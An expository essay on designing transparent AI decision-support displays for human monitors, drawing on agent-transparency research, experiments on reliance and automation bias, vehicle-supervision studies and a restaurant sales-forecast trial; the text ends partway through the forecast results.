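# Design principles for transparent AI decision support under close human monitoring

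## Transparency for the person who monitors an AI adviser

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use it to suggest diagnoses, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and companies to forecast sales. The monitor is the person who reviews the advice and can accept, change or reject it. Designers have to choose what to show the monitor. Research on that choice draws on military human-factors work, information-systems design and experiments on how people take advice.

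*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on compensation for harm from medical AI, describes a typical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain. She takes the history, gets an ECG and blood tests, and then consults an AI system for chest pain, as the department's guideline requires. If the system proposes sending the patient home but the screen shows only the word "discharge" and an approve button, she can either approve the proposal without checking it or redo the whole assessment in her head, in which case the software has saved her no work.

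Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions under which a person who oversees an AI system can reliably reduce its risks. The doctor needs causal power, meaning that rejecting the advice must change what happens to the patient. (A button that changes nothing is a "pseudo-option".) She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see that harm is coming and what would avert it. She needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job, and she has to want to prevent the harm. A screen mostly affects epistemic access, so even a very good one does little for a doctor whose department discharges patients whatever she clicks.

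### Three levels of agent transparency

Designers most often borrow a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory for this. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) describe it with operators of military robots in mind. They define agent transparency as how well an interface lets a person understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. An agent here is any system that proposes or takes actions with some independence. The paper divides the information into three levels, which the chest-pain case can illustrate (the clinical details are invented).

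Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its aims and the action it proposes. The screen shows the doctor that the system checks only for a heart attack, that it has one ECG and one blood test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), and that it proposes discharge.

Level 2 covers the reasoning and the constraints on it. The ECG was normal and the troponin was low. The system treats a single low troponin as sufficient when the pain began more than three hours earlier. Nobody entered a time of onset, so the system used that rule by default.

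Level 3 covers the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The screen shows the estimated chance of a heart attack in the next month, with a warning that the estimate is much less certain if the pain is recent.

The patient has told the doctor that the pain started an hour ago. Troponin takes time to rise, so the advice rests on a false assumption, and the doctor can see this only because the screen displays the rule. A later paper on the same model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives a similar military example. An agent shows that its plan respects constraints x, y and z. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, sees that z no longer matters and tells the agent to drop it. Without the display, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be better.

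Chen and colleagues modelled the levels on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Transparency is a property of the screen, and a screen full of information does not guarantee that the doctor has situation awareness. Situation awareness also builds up in order, since nobody can foresee a patient's course without understanding the patient's present state. The levels of transparency do not have to build up this way. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

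Designers can therefore leave some information out, and they have reason to, because every added item takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, but later experiments found this in some tasks and not in others. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which applies the three levels to newer AI agents, suggests varying the content with the situation. People who know a task well can often infer what an agent is about to do from basic status information, while planning and uncertain phases call for the higher levels.

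### Why trust, agreement and accuracy come apart

Chen and colleagues explicitly did not expect such a screen to make doctors trust the system more. If the screen shows that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less, so increased trust is a poor way to judge the screen.

Researchers use three terms to describe how a monitor acts on an AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is the share of cases in which the monitor's decision matches the AI's.

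Take 30 patients and a system that is right about 20 of them. The only options are to admit or discharge, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Four doctors might behave like this:

| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
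| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Two doctors, A and B, can agree with an AI equally often even though A is always right and B is right only a third of the time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Two other doctors, C and D, can be equally accurate even though C accepts all of the AI's advice and D rejects half of its correct advice. A hospital that audited only outcomes would rate C and D the same and miss that they need different help.

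None of the columns measures trust. C may sign because she believes in the system or because the waiting room is full. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that over-reliance rose somewhat with how related people felt to the AI, a scale that includes trust (r = 0.22), and very slightly with how much they enjoyed the task (r = 0.10). Accuracy also rose with relatedness (r = 0.26). Perhaps people who feel more related to an AI follow it more, whether it is right or wrong, and are more accurate as long as it is mostly right.

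The table simplifies in two ways. With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject wrong advice and then pick another wrong answer, an outcome that Chen and colleagues list separately as an error. And acceptance reveals little if the doctor had already reached the same diagnosis before she looked at the screen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Two ratios summarise these cases:

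- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect monitor scores 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who approves all the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. To calculate these ratios, an experimenter must collect the person's own answer before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. If hospital software puts its advice on the chart before the doctor has formed a view, there is no first answer, so nobody can calculate either ratio from the hospital's records.

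Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because nothing prompted them. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. These conditions are typical of emergency departments. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct but raised them by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software, apparently because they assumed that no warning meant no problem.

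Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the size of the drop could be quite different in practice.

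### From interview to requirement, principle, feature and test

Design researchers usually develop an interface in stages. They interview users and condense the answers into design requirements, which state what a system must achieve for its users. From these they derive design principles, which are general instructions for building a class of systems that meet the requirements. They then put the principles into practice through design features, which are concrete parts of an interface, and test whether the features work. For the chest-pain system, a doctor might tell an interviewer that she ignores the tool because she cannot see why it recommends discharge. The requirement would be that doctors can check the grounds for a discharge before they sign it. The principle would be to build diagnostic systems that can show their reasoning. The feature would be a panel listing the findings that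 most influenced the recommendation, and in the test doctors would judge a set of cases with and without the panel.

Interviews identify users' stated needs, meaning what they say they want to be shown, but these depend on the question asked. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 users, builders and regulators of generative AI and asked them to pick the three most useful transparency features in different scenarios. Only 12% of ordinary users picked a statement of what the system should not be used for when the scenario was a low-stakes query, compared with 44% when it was a health question. An interviewer who had asked only about everyday use would have left that feature out. People also cannot ask for what they have never heard of, and only 29% of these users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests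 and limits.

Other methods make up for some of this. In a co-design workshop, prospective users sort, sketch and vote on options. Smith and colleagues had users read three cases in which generative AI had misled someone, then vote on the features they would have wanted. A literature synthesis collects candidate features that no user would think of, and the one by Smith and colleagues supplied most of the 13 features in the survey. Task analysis breaks the job into steps and identifies the information each step requires. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) does this informally for an AI's answer to a medical question. The doctor has to check that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them properly, then that the conclusion follows and fits the patient. Following a citation is easy, but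 checking the conclusion can take as much work as reaching it unaided, which few doctors would volunteer in an interview about what they want on a screen.

Requirements and principles lose detail as they become more general. "I can't see why" may have been a complaint about time, and a longer explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. A principle such as "show the reasoning" also fits many features, some of them bad. Ashoo notes that a language model's explanation of its recommendation is itself generated text, and that doctors should not assume it records how the model got there. A panel showing such an explanation would satisfy the principle but could still mislead doctors.

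Of the five methods, only a controlled test can show whether a feature improves decisions, provided it measures the right thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at catching errors, which is most of the reason for having a monitor. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

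Users can want features that tests don't show to be helpful. In Smith and colleagues' survey, users rated the importance of a marker showing the AI's confidence 55 points above its availability on a 100-point scale, one of the widest gaps in the survey. Yet Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They report a positive effect for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the advice. The finding on uncertainty comes from only one experiment, which used a different task from the survey's. Still, it is reason enough not to treat confidence markers as proven to work just because users want them.

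### When a principle carries over to another setting

In 2022, researchers who tried two transparency features with restaurant managers suggested that the resulting principles might also apply to medical and judicial decisions. Whether they do depends on how closely those settings resemble restaurant management in the ways that made the features work. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the effect of AI support depends on the task, so different decisions may need different support. The experimental evidence is also narrow. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI.

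The most obvious difference is time. A manager planning next week's shifts can open a panel and think about what it shows, but an emergency doctor may never have time to open it and so would get no help from it.

The monitor also needs a way to check the advice against independent evidence. The doctor can ask the patient when the pain began, or repeat the blood test in a few hours. A judge who reads that a defendant is likely to reoffend can check the record behind the prediction but not the prediction itself, because it is about the future.

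The settings differ even more in how much feedback monitors get on errors. Sales figures show within days whether a sales forecast was wrong. A doctor who wrongly sends a patient home may never find out, because the patient may go to another hospital. A judge who keeps a defendant in custody cannot find out what the defendant would have done if released. Monitors who get no feedback have little chance to learn where a system tends to fail, so the screen has to show this information.

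Whether higher stakes make people check an AI's advice more carefully may depend on who would be harmed by an error. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when an error would mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But Ashoo reports a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an older model, and did no better as the clinical stakes rose. The difference might be explained by the fact that a clinician's oversight harms the patient rather than the clinician. The study cannot settle this, because the clinical encounters were simulated and nobody could have been hurt.

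Accountability also affects what the monitor needs to see. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association now assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must still answer for treatment decisions. A restaurant manager who overrides a forecast mostly has to deal with the result, whereas a doctor may have to justify a discharge months later to people who were not there. She therefore needs the system's reasons on record, even if she only had time to read the proposed action and the likely outcome when she decided.

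## Operators supervising uncrewed vehicles

Armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles at once. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, lists the risks: the operator may lose track of the situation, rely too much on the software, or lose the skill to do the job without it. Operators often can't tell why the software chose a particular plan.

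Chen and colleagues developed the three levels of agent transparency with two US Defense Department projects in mind. One was a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, and the other was a planning agent that assigns air, ground and sea vehicles to missions. Besides Endsley's theory of situation awareness, they drew on John Lee's proposal to show operators a system's purpose, process and performance, and on a computer science framework that describes an agent by its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to.

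### Goal-directed task analysis

The levels describe kinds of information, but a designer still has to find out which facts a particular job requires. Endsley's method for finding them is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, leaving aside the screens and procedures they use now. The analyst arranges the answers as a tree of goals and subgoals, identifies the decisions each subgoal involves, and works out what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision well. Other operators then check and correct the tree.

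In an invented example, an operator guards a harbour with uncrewed boats and aircraft. Her main goal is to protect the harbour, and one subgoal is to identify an approaching boat, which involves deciding which vehicle to send. She must perceive where each vehicle is, how fast it travels, what sensors it carries and where there is fog. She must understand which vehicles can arrive in time and have sensors that work in fog. She must also predict where the boat will be when the vehicle arrives, and which part of the harbour the vehicle will leave unguarded.

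Operators in these interviews describe decisions, which is safer than asking them to choose features for a screen. But the method depends on what experts can put into words, and it produces a list of facts about the harbour. The designer then has to work out what the operator needs to know about the agent's plan. If the agent ranks vehicles by speed and sensors but leaves out the unguarded stretch, the operator won't notice the omission unless the screen shows which factors the agent used.

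Chen and colleagues describe a display in which each vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and more solid the better its equipment suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see from its large but faint icon that it would arrive soon but is poorly equipped for the mission.

### Adding one level at a time

The best-known test of the model is an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students played an operator defending a base with several kinds of vehicle. For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Participants also received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the mission.

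Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed projections and their uncertainty, using see-through wedges and icons, along with sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." In three of every eight missions, plan A was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

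Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and how far the basic display fell short of them. The other figures below are calculated from these.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement with the agent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plus reasoning | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plus projection and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

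With the basic display, participants did little better than the 62.5% they would have got right by approving every plan A. The reasoning helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. The last addition helped them almost entirely with rejecting bad plans. Correct decisions rose by 18 percentage points, although how often participants agreed with the agent hardly changed.

The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help with catching errors. The result was better in Mercado's study, probably because participants could compare the agent's reasoning with intelligence that the agent lacked. An explanation helps much less when the monitor has no information beyond what the system has.

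The fuller displays did not slow participants down, and neither questionnaires nor objective measures showed a higher workload. Participants who saw the fullest display put more trust in the agent's ability to choose a plan than those who saw only the plans, but they did not put more trust in its analysis of information. They became both more trusting and more willing to overrule the agent, which makes sense if they trusted it partly because they could see where it might be wrong.

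Since the fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used the base-defence task again. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, their first display showed plans and reasoning, the next added projections, and the fullest also added uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload did not rise. This time, though, participants took longer to decide as the display grew fuller, probably because they had more to read. They also reported more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information, a measure that had not changed in Mercado's experiment.

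*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an early evaluation of the interface, found that usability ratings appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance improved. Bhaskara points out that the evaluation did not report full statistics, so the size of either change is unclear. But a design team that relied on the ratings might well have removed the uncertainty information, even though it accompanied the best decisions.

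### When more detail did not help

In another line of experiments, an agent advised participants on the route of a military convoy. The shortest message only recommended a change of route. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog, and the longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. But participants who also saw the age of the report accepted wrong recommendations about as often as those who saw no reason, and they reported more trust than those who saw the reason without the age.

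An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog had since lifted or thickened, and participants could not tell which. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* likewise suggests that the ambiguity of the extra item caused the problem. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and adding the agent's reasons did not help overall. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than others when the reasons were shown, though the two groups did not differ without them.

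In the supply robot experiment, participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot's display. The simulation paused periodically for questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood and predicted its behaviour best when the display included projections. Adding uncertainty information did not further improve their answers or increase their trust. But participants were not asked to accept or reject a plan, so the experiment could not test whether uncertainty information would help them catch mistakes.

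Uncertainty information also varies in how specific it is. Mercado's display showed a specific uncertainty, the effect of fog on speed, and participants could check whether any message dealt with it. A general confidence rating gives the operator nothing specific to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which a more transparent display led participants to use advice about vehicles more accurately, while information about the system's confidence did not.

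Chen and colleagues warned that people misread numerical probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommended ranges or graphics instead, and cited an air traffic experiment in which drawing the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than giving one overall probability. Showing which part of a plan is uncertain is probably best, although the vehicle experiments have not compared that directly with a confidence rating.

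### Proposals, supervision and watching

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Just over half were military. The benefit depended largely on what the operator had to do.

The benefit of transparency was clearest in the six studies in which people responded to proposals. Several found that transparency led people to accept more good proposals or reject more bad ones, and none found that it made these decisions less accurate or increased workload. Its effect on speed was inconsistent. In one of these studies, airline pilots judged an automated planner's proposals for diverting aircraft to other airports, and they checked the plans less when the display was more transparent. The display may have saved them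 work, or the reduced checking may be an early sign of automation bias.

Results were also fairly good when people supervised automation and could step in. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson ran three such experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, operators either saw the automation's activity displayed next to the components it controlled or received spoken and visual reports of it. They responded faster to faults, noticed more problems and found the work less demanding. They rated their awareness of the situation higher only when the spoken reports included both what equipment had failed and why.

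The third experiment used a more independent agent that started up the whole plant, and its activity appeared on separate screens. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer deviations and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the additional screens drew attention away from the plant. Both the agent and the layout had changed, so it is unclear which caused the decline. Still, hospitals have some reason to hesitate before putting an AI's reasoning in a separate window.

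The evidence was unclear for people who only watched the automation. Six studies covered this group, and most did not measure performance because the participants had nothing to do.

The review only partly supports the theory behind the levels, which is that a transparent display improves situation awareness and that better awareness improves decisions. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and three of those found that performance improved while awareness improved or stayed the same. Results can also depend on how awareness is measured. In one study, a test of participants' knowledge showed an improvement, but a questionnaire about their own awareness did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues think such questionnaires may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

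### Time pressure and choosing one's own display

Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and others at the University of Western Australia have continued this work with a simpler task, in which an automated aid advises participants on which of two vehicles to send on a mission. In their earlier experiments, a more transparent display made people's use of the advice more accurate by about 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

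In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency again made people more accurate, but letting them choose the level of transparency gave no advantage over a fixed setting. Choice might be expected to help, since operators differ in experience and missions differ in difficulty. But participants may not know which information will help them, or choosing may take up attention they need for the mission.

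Time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and can increase their workload. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a vehicle task to study how far transparency can offset these effects. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that operators in a hurry could do without the reasoning behind the advice. The 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review don't test it either, because they all compared displays with less information to ones with more. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* still recommends brief cues when time is critical. This is plausible, but the vehicle experiments offer little direct support for leaving out the reasoning specifically.

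Transparency does not always improve accuracy, and a full, orderly set of reasons can make bad advice more convincing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually makes decisions more accurate, but that some studies have found no benefit, and others have found less accurate decisions because people became more inclined to agree with the automation.

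### Students, fixed error rates and known answers

In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the job, mainly students and local residents. Only four used people the review counts as experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. The nuclear experiments therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests, and they include both a clear success and a clear failure. In a more recent experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes this line of work, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on workload. So the finding of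 no added workload, at least, is not limited to students.

Experts could gain more or less than students do from seeing the agent's reasoning. They know more things that the agent doesn't, so they have more to compare its reasoning with. But they may also be able to infer the reasoning from the plan, in which case displaying it adds little.

The share of wrong advice is a bigger problem for applying the figures. Mercado and colleagues made the agent wrong in three missions out of eight, and few organisations would put such an agent into service. Suppose the agent were wrong once in 20 missions and operators with the fullest display still accepted 89% of good plans and rejected 81% of bad ones. They would be right 88.6% of the time, while someone who approved every plan would be right 95% of the time. At those acceptance and rejection rates, operators would do better than blanket approval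 only if the agent were wrong more than about 12% of the time, or if accepting a bad plan did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

People who rarely see an error accept more advice, so they would reject fewer good plans and probably miss more of the bad ones. An experiment with frequent errors can show that a display helps people who are already looking for mistakes, but it gives little indication of how they would do in the hundredth mission after 99 good plans.

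A fixed error rate also gives operators something stable to learn. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined level of performance. They add that newer agents that retain information between missions may behave differently from week to week. Even if an excellent display taught an operator when to overrule such an agent, the agent might make different kinds of errors a month later.

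Finally, the experimenters had decided in advance which plan was right, so they could score every decision. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the 73 students worked through 150 missions and could earn a performance bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. But an operator in the field who rejects plan A sees only how plan B turns out. If plan B goes badly, she can't tell whether she was wrong to overrule the agent, because plan A might have gone worse.

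## Restaurant managers correcting a sales forecast

Researchers can usually compare both an AI's sales forecast and a manager's correction with the restaurant's actual sales, because customers turn up whichever forecast the manager used. A military operator who rejects a plan, by contrast, never finds out how it would have gone. In *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Vössing, Kühl and colleagues (2022) followed two experienced restaurant managers doing their own jobs with an AI whose mistakes were not staged.

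The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worked with a company whose software helps restaurants plan shifts. Wages typically make up a third of a restaurant's costs. Managers usually draw up the next week's schedule on a Thursday, so they need forecasts of hourly revenue days ahead. The software bases these on past revenue, the weather forecast and public holidays. A manager can change the figure for a whole day or a single hour, and may have a good reason to, such as a street festival that the software doesn't account for. But before the researchers added anything to the screen, both managers' changes made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

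### Design science and the three gaps

Vössing and colleagues describe their work as design science research, which *Design Science Research in Information Systems* (Vaishnavi, Kuechler and Duraisamy, 2025) defines as learning through building. Researchers make something, evaluate it and draw general knowledge from the result. Companies also build and evaluate things, but they usually try to remove the unknowns before they start, whereas design researchers choose a project because of its unknowns. From the first balloons through the First World War, aeronautical engineers learned almost entirely by building aircraft on intuition and studying how they performed. The effects of a forecasting screen are much harder to detect than a crash, so more depends on how carefully the researchers design the trial.

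To explain why transparency should help, Vössing and colleagues used the three-gap framework. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, developed it to explain why marketing managers undervalue software that would improve their decisions. It compares the manager's mental model, the model inside the software, and reality:

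- Gap 1 lies between the manager and the software.
- Gap 2 lies between the software and reality.
- Gap 3 lies between the manager and reality.

Suppose a manager is choosing which customers should get a mailing. She thinks a recent purchase best predicts another, while the software gives more weight to how often customers buy. If the software is nearly right, moving her mental model closer to the software's also makes it more accurate. In an experiment by Kayande and colleagues, participants changed their mental models significantly only when the software showed them both how much better they could do and what to correct. The later journal article, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, also aims to align the user's mental model with the software's.

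This reasoning assumes that the software's model of the situation is better than the user's. But the restaurant software's model leaves out a concert next door, and a manager who had learned exactly the same model would miss the extra customers too. Vössing and colleagues kept the framework but wanted managers to contribute knowledge the AI lacked. To do that, a manager has to know when to adjust her forecast towards the software's and when to keep her own.

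### From 14 interviews to two principles

The researchers interviewed 14 staff planners from five restaurant chains, for one to two hours each. (An appendix counts 16 interviews, apparently because it lists two of the planners under two chains.) One planner said that accurate forecasts require knowing what is on in the city, and another tried to record events in his own schedule. A third said he would not use software he could not overrule.

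The researchers derived three design requirements from these interviews: the AI should support people rather than replace them, explain its recommendations, and improve outcomes. The software already met the first, since planners could overwrite any forecast. The third is a goal of almost any decision aid and gives designers little guidance on what to put on the screen. Only the second, explaining recommendations, called for something new.

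A five-person focus group of restaurant experts and specialists in software, machine learning and design then discussed mock-ups. This led to two design principles: the system should be able to communicate its reasoning, and it should be able to communicate its uncertainty.

The interviews solidly support the principle about reasoning. Planners were sceptical of automated forecasts and said they needed to understand the reasoning behind a forecast before they would accept it. Some already checked the AI's figures against the weather forecast and revenue from the same day a year earlier. The principle also matches the second level of agent transparency, which covers an agent's reasoning.

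The principle about uncertainty draws more on the three-level model. None of the three requirements mentions uncertainty, and the planners' comments were about local events. Vössing and colleagues linked those comments to the third level using an earlier paper in which Stowers and colleagues noted that no system is likely to have complete information about the world. The same interviews could have produced a narrower principle, such as "tell users what the forecast leaves out", which would have better described what the researchers went on to build.

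They built nothing for the first level, which covers the system's current state, aims and proposed action. The proposed action was the forecast, which was already on the screen. But Vössing and colleagues also place the system's current performance at this level, and neither new feature showed managers how accurate recent forecasts had been.

### A data toolbar and a list of events

One design feature, the "explanation component", was a toolbar where managers could open the data that the AI used: the weather forecast, the restaurant's past revenue and an overview of holidays.

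The toolbar did not show how the AI used the data. Suppose the forecast for Friday is €4,000 and the toolbar shows rain. The manager can't tell whether the AI subtracted €50 or €500 for the rain, or whether it treated rain on a Friday differently from rain on a Monday. Vössing and colleagues considered it infeasible to communicate the full reasoning of such complex models. The manager still learns that the AI accounted for the rain, and can avoid subtracting for it again.

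*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which people predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. For instance, if the algorithm predicted 100 sales and a participant expected 140, the participant might always settle on 120. That is too low if the participant knows about a promotion missing from the algorithm's data, and needlessly high if the participant has no extra information. This habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling participants which data the algorithm used cut error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In a further experiment, encouraging people to adjust only for what they alone knew cut error by 34%.

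The other feature, the "uncertainty component", listed events near the restaurant, either for a chosen day or on a calendar. The AI did not account for events in its forecast, so the list showed managers a possible cause of error, but they had to judge for themselves how large the error might be. The list gave no probability, range (such as "€3,500 to €4,500") or confidence rating. It resembles the fog warning in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, which also gave people something specific to check.

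The events list also gave the manager information that a good local calendar could have supplied. If the list helped, the manager may have benefited from hearing about a concert rather than from learning that the AI had left concerts out. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to give another manager the same list without indicating how it related to the forecast.

A manager correcting a forecast needs to know what it includes and what it omits. The researchers tested a feature for each, but no manager in the trial got both.

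### Six weeks at two restaurants

The two restaurants belonged to the same chain, stood less than a kilometre apart, and were similar in size, profitability and opening hours. Both managers had more than five years' experience and already used the software. The researchers recorded three weekly planning rounds at each restaurant. They then added the toolbar at one and the events list at the other, and recorded three more rounds at each.

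The researchers measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average miss by that of a simple guess, in this case that each hour's sales would equal those of the same hour a week earlier. Suppose this guess missed by €100 on average in past data. The AI forecasts sales for three lunch hours and misses by €50, €60 and €40, an average of €50, so its scaled error is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the forecast's average miss is smaller than the guess's. The manager then corrects the forecast for the middle hour, reducing that miss from €60 to €30. The average miss falls to €40 and the scaled error to 0.4, a 20% reduction.

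The researchers also sorted the adjustments by direction. If the AI forecasts €1,000 and the restaurant takes €1,100, a manager who enters €1,050 has moved the right way but not far enough. A manager who enters €1,300 has overshot, and one who enters €950 has moved the wrong way. An overshoot can still improve the forecast, since entering €1,150 would halve the AI's error.

| | Toolbar: before | Toolbar: after | Events list: before | Events list: after |
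|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly forecasts | 310 | 293 | 314 | 321 |
| Share adjusted | 35.16% | 63.14% | 53.18% | 50.78% |
| Adjustments in the wrong direction | 49.54% | 43.78% | 46.11% | 41.11% |
| Adjustments that overshot | 26.61% | 14.05% | 8.38% | 16.56% |
| Adjustments that fell short | 23.85% | 42.17% | 45.51% | 42.33% |
| AI's scaled error | 0.5238 | 0.5688 | 0.3750 | 0.4246 |
| Manager's scaled error | 0.5458 | 0.5440 | 0.3778 | 0.4174 |
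| Effect of adjustments on error | 4.19% worse | 4.37% better | 0.73% worse | 1.68% better |

In the first three weeks, both managers' corrections made the forecasts less accurate on average. Their choice of whether to raise or lower a forecast was not much better than chance. In the next three weeks, both managers' corrections improved the forecasts slightly. If the crude guess missed by €100 an hour, the manager with the toolbar would have reduced the average miss from about €57 to €54, and the manager with the events list would have reduced it by less than €1.

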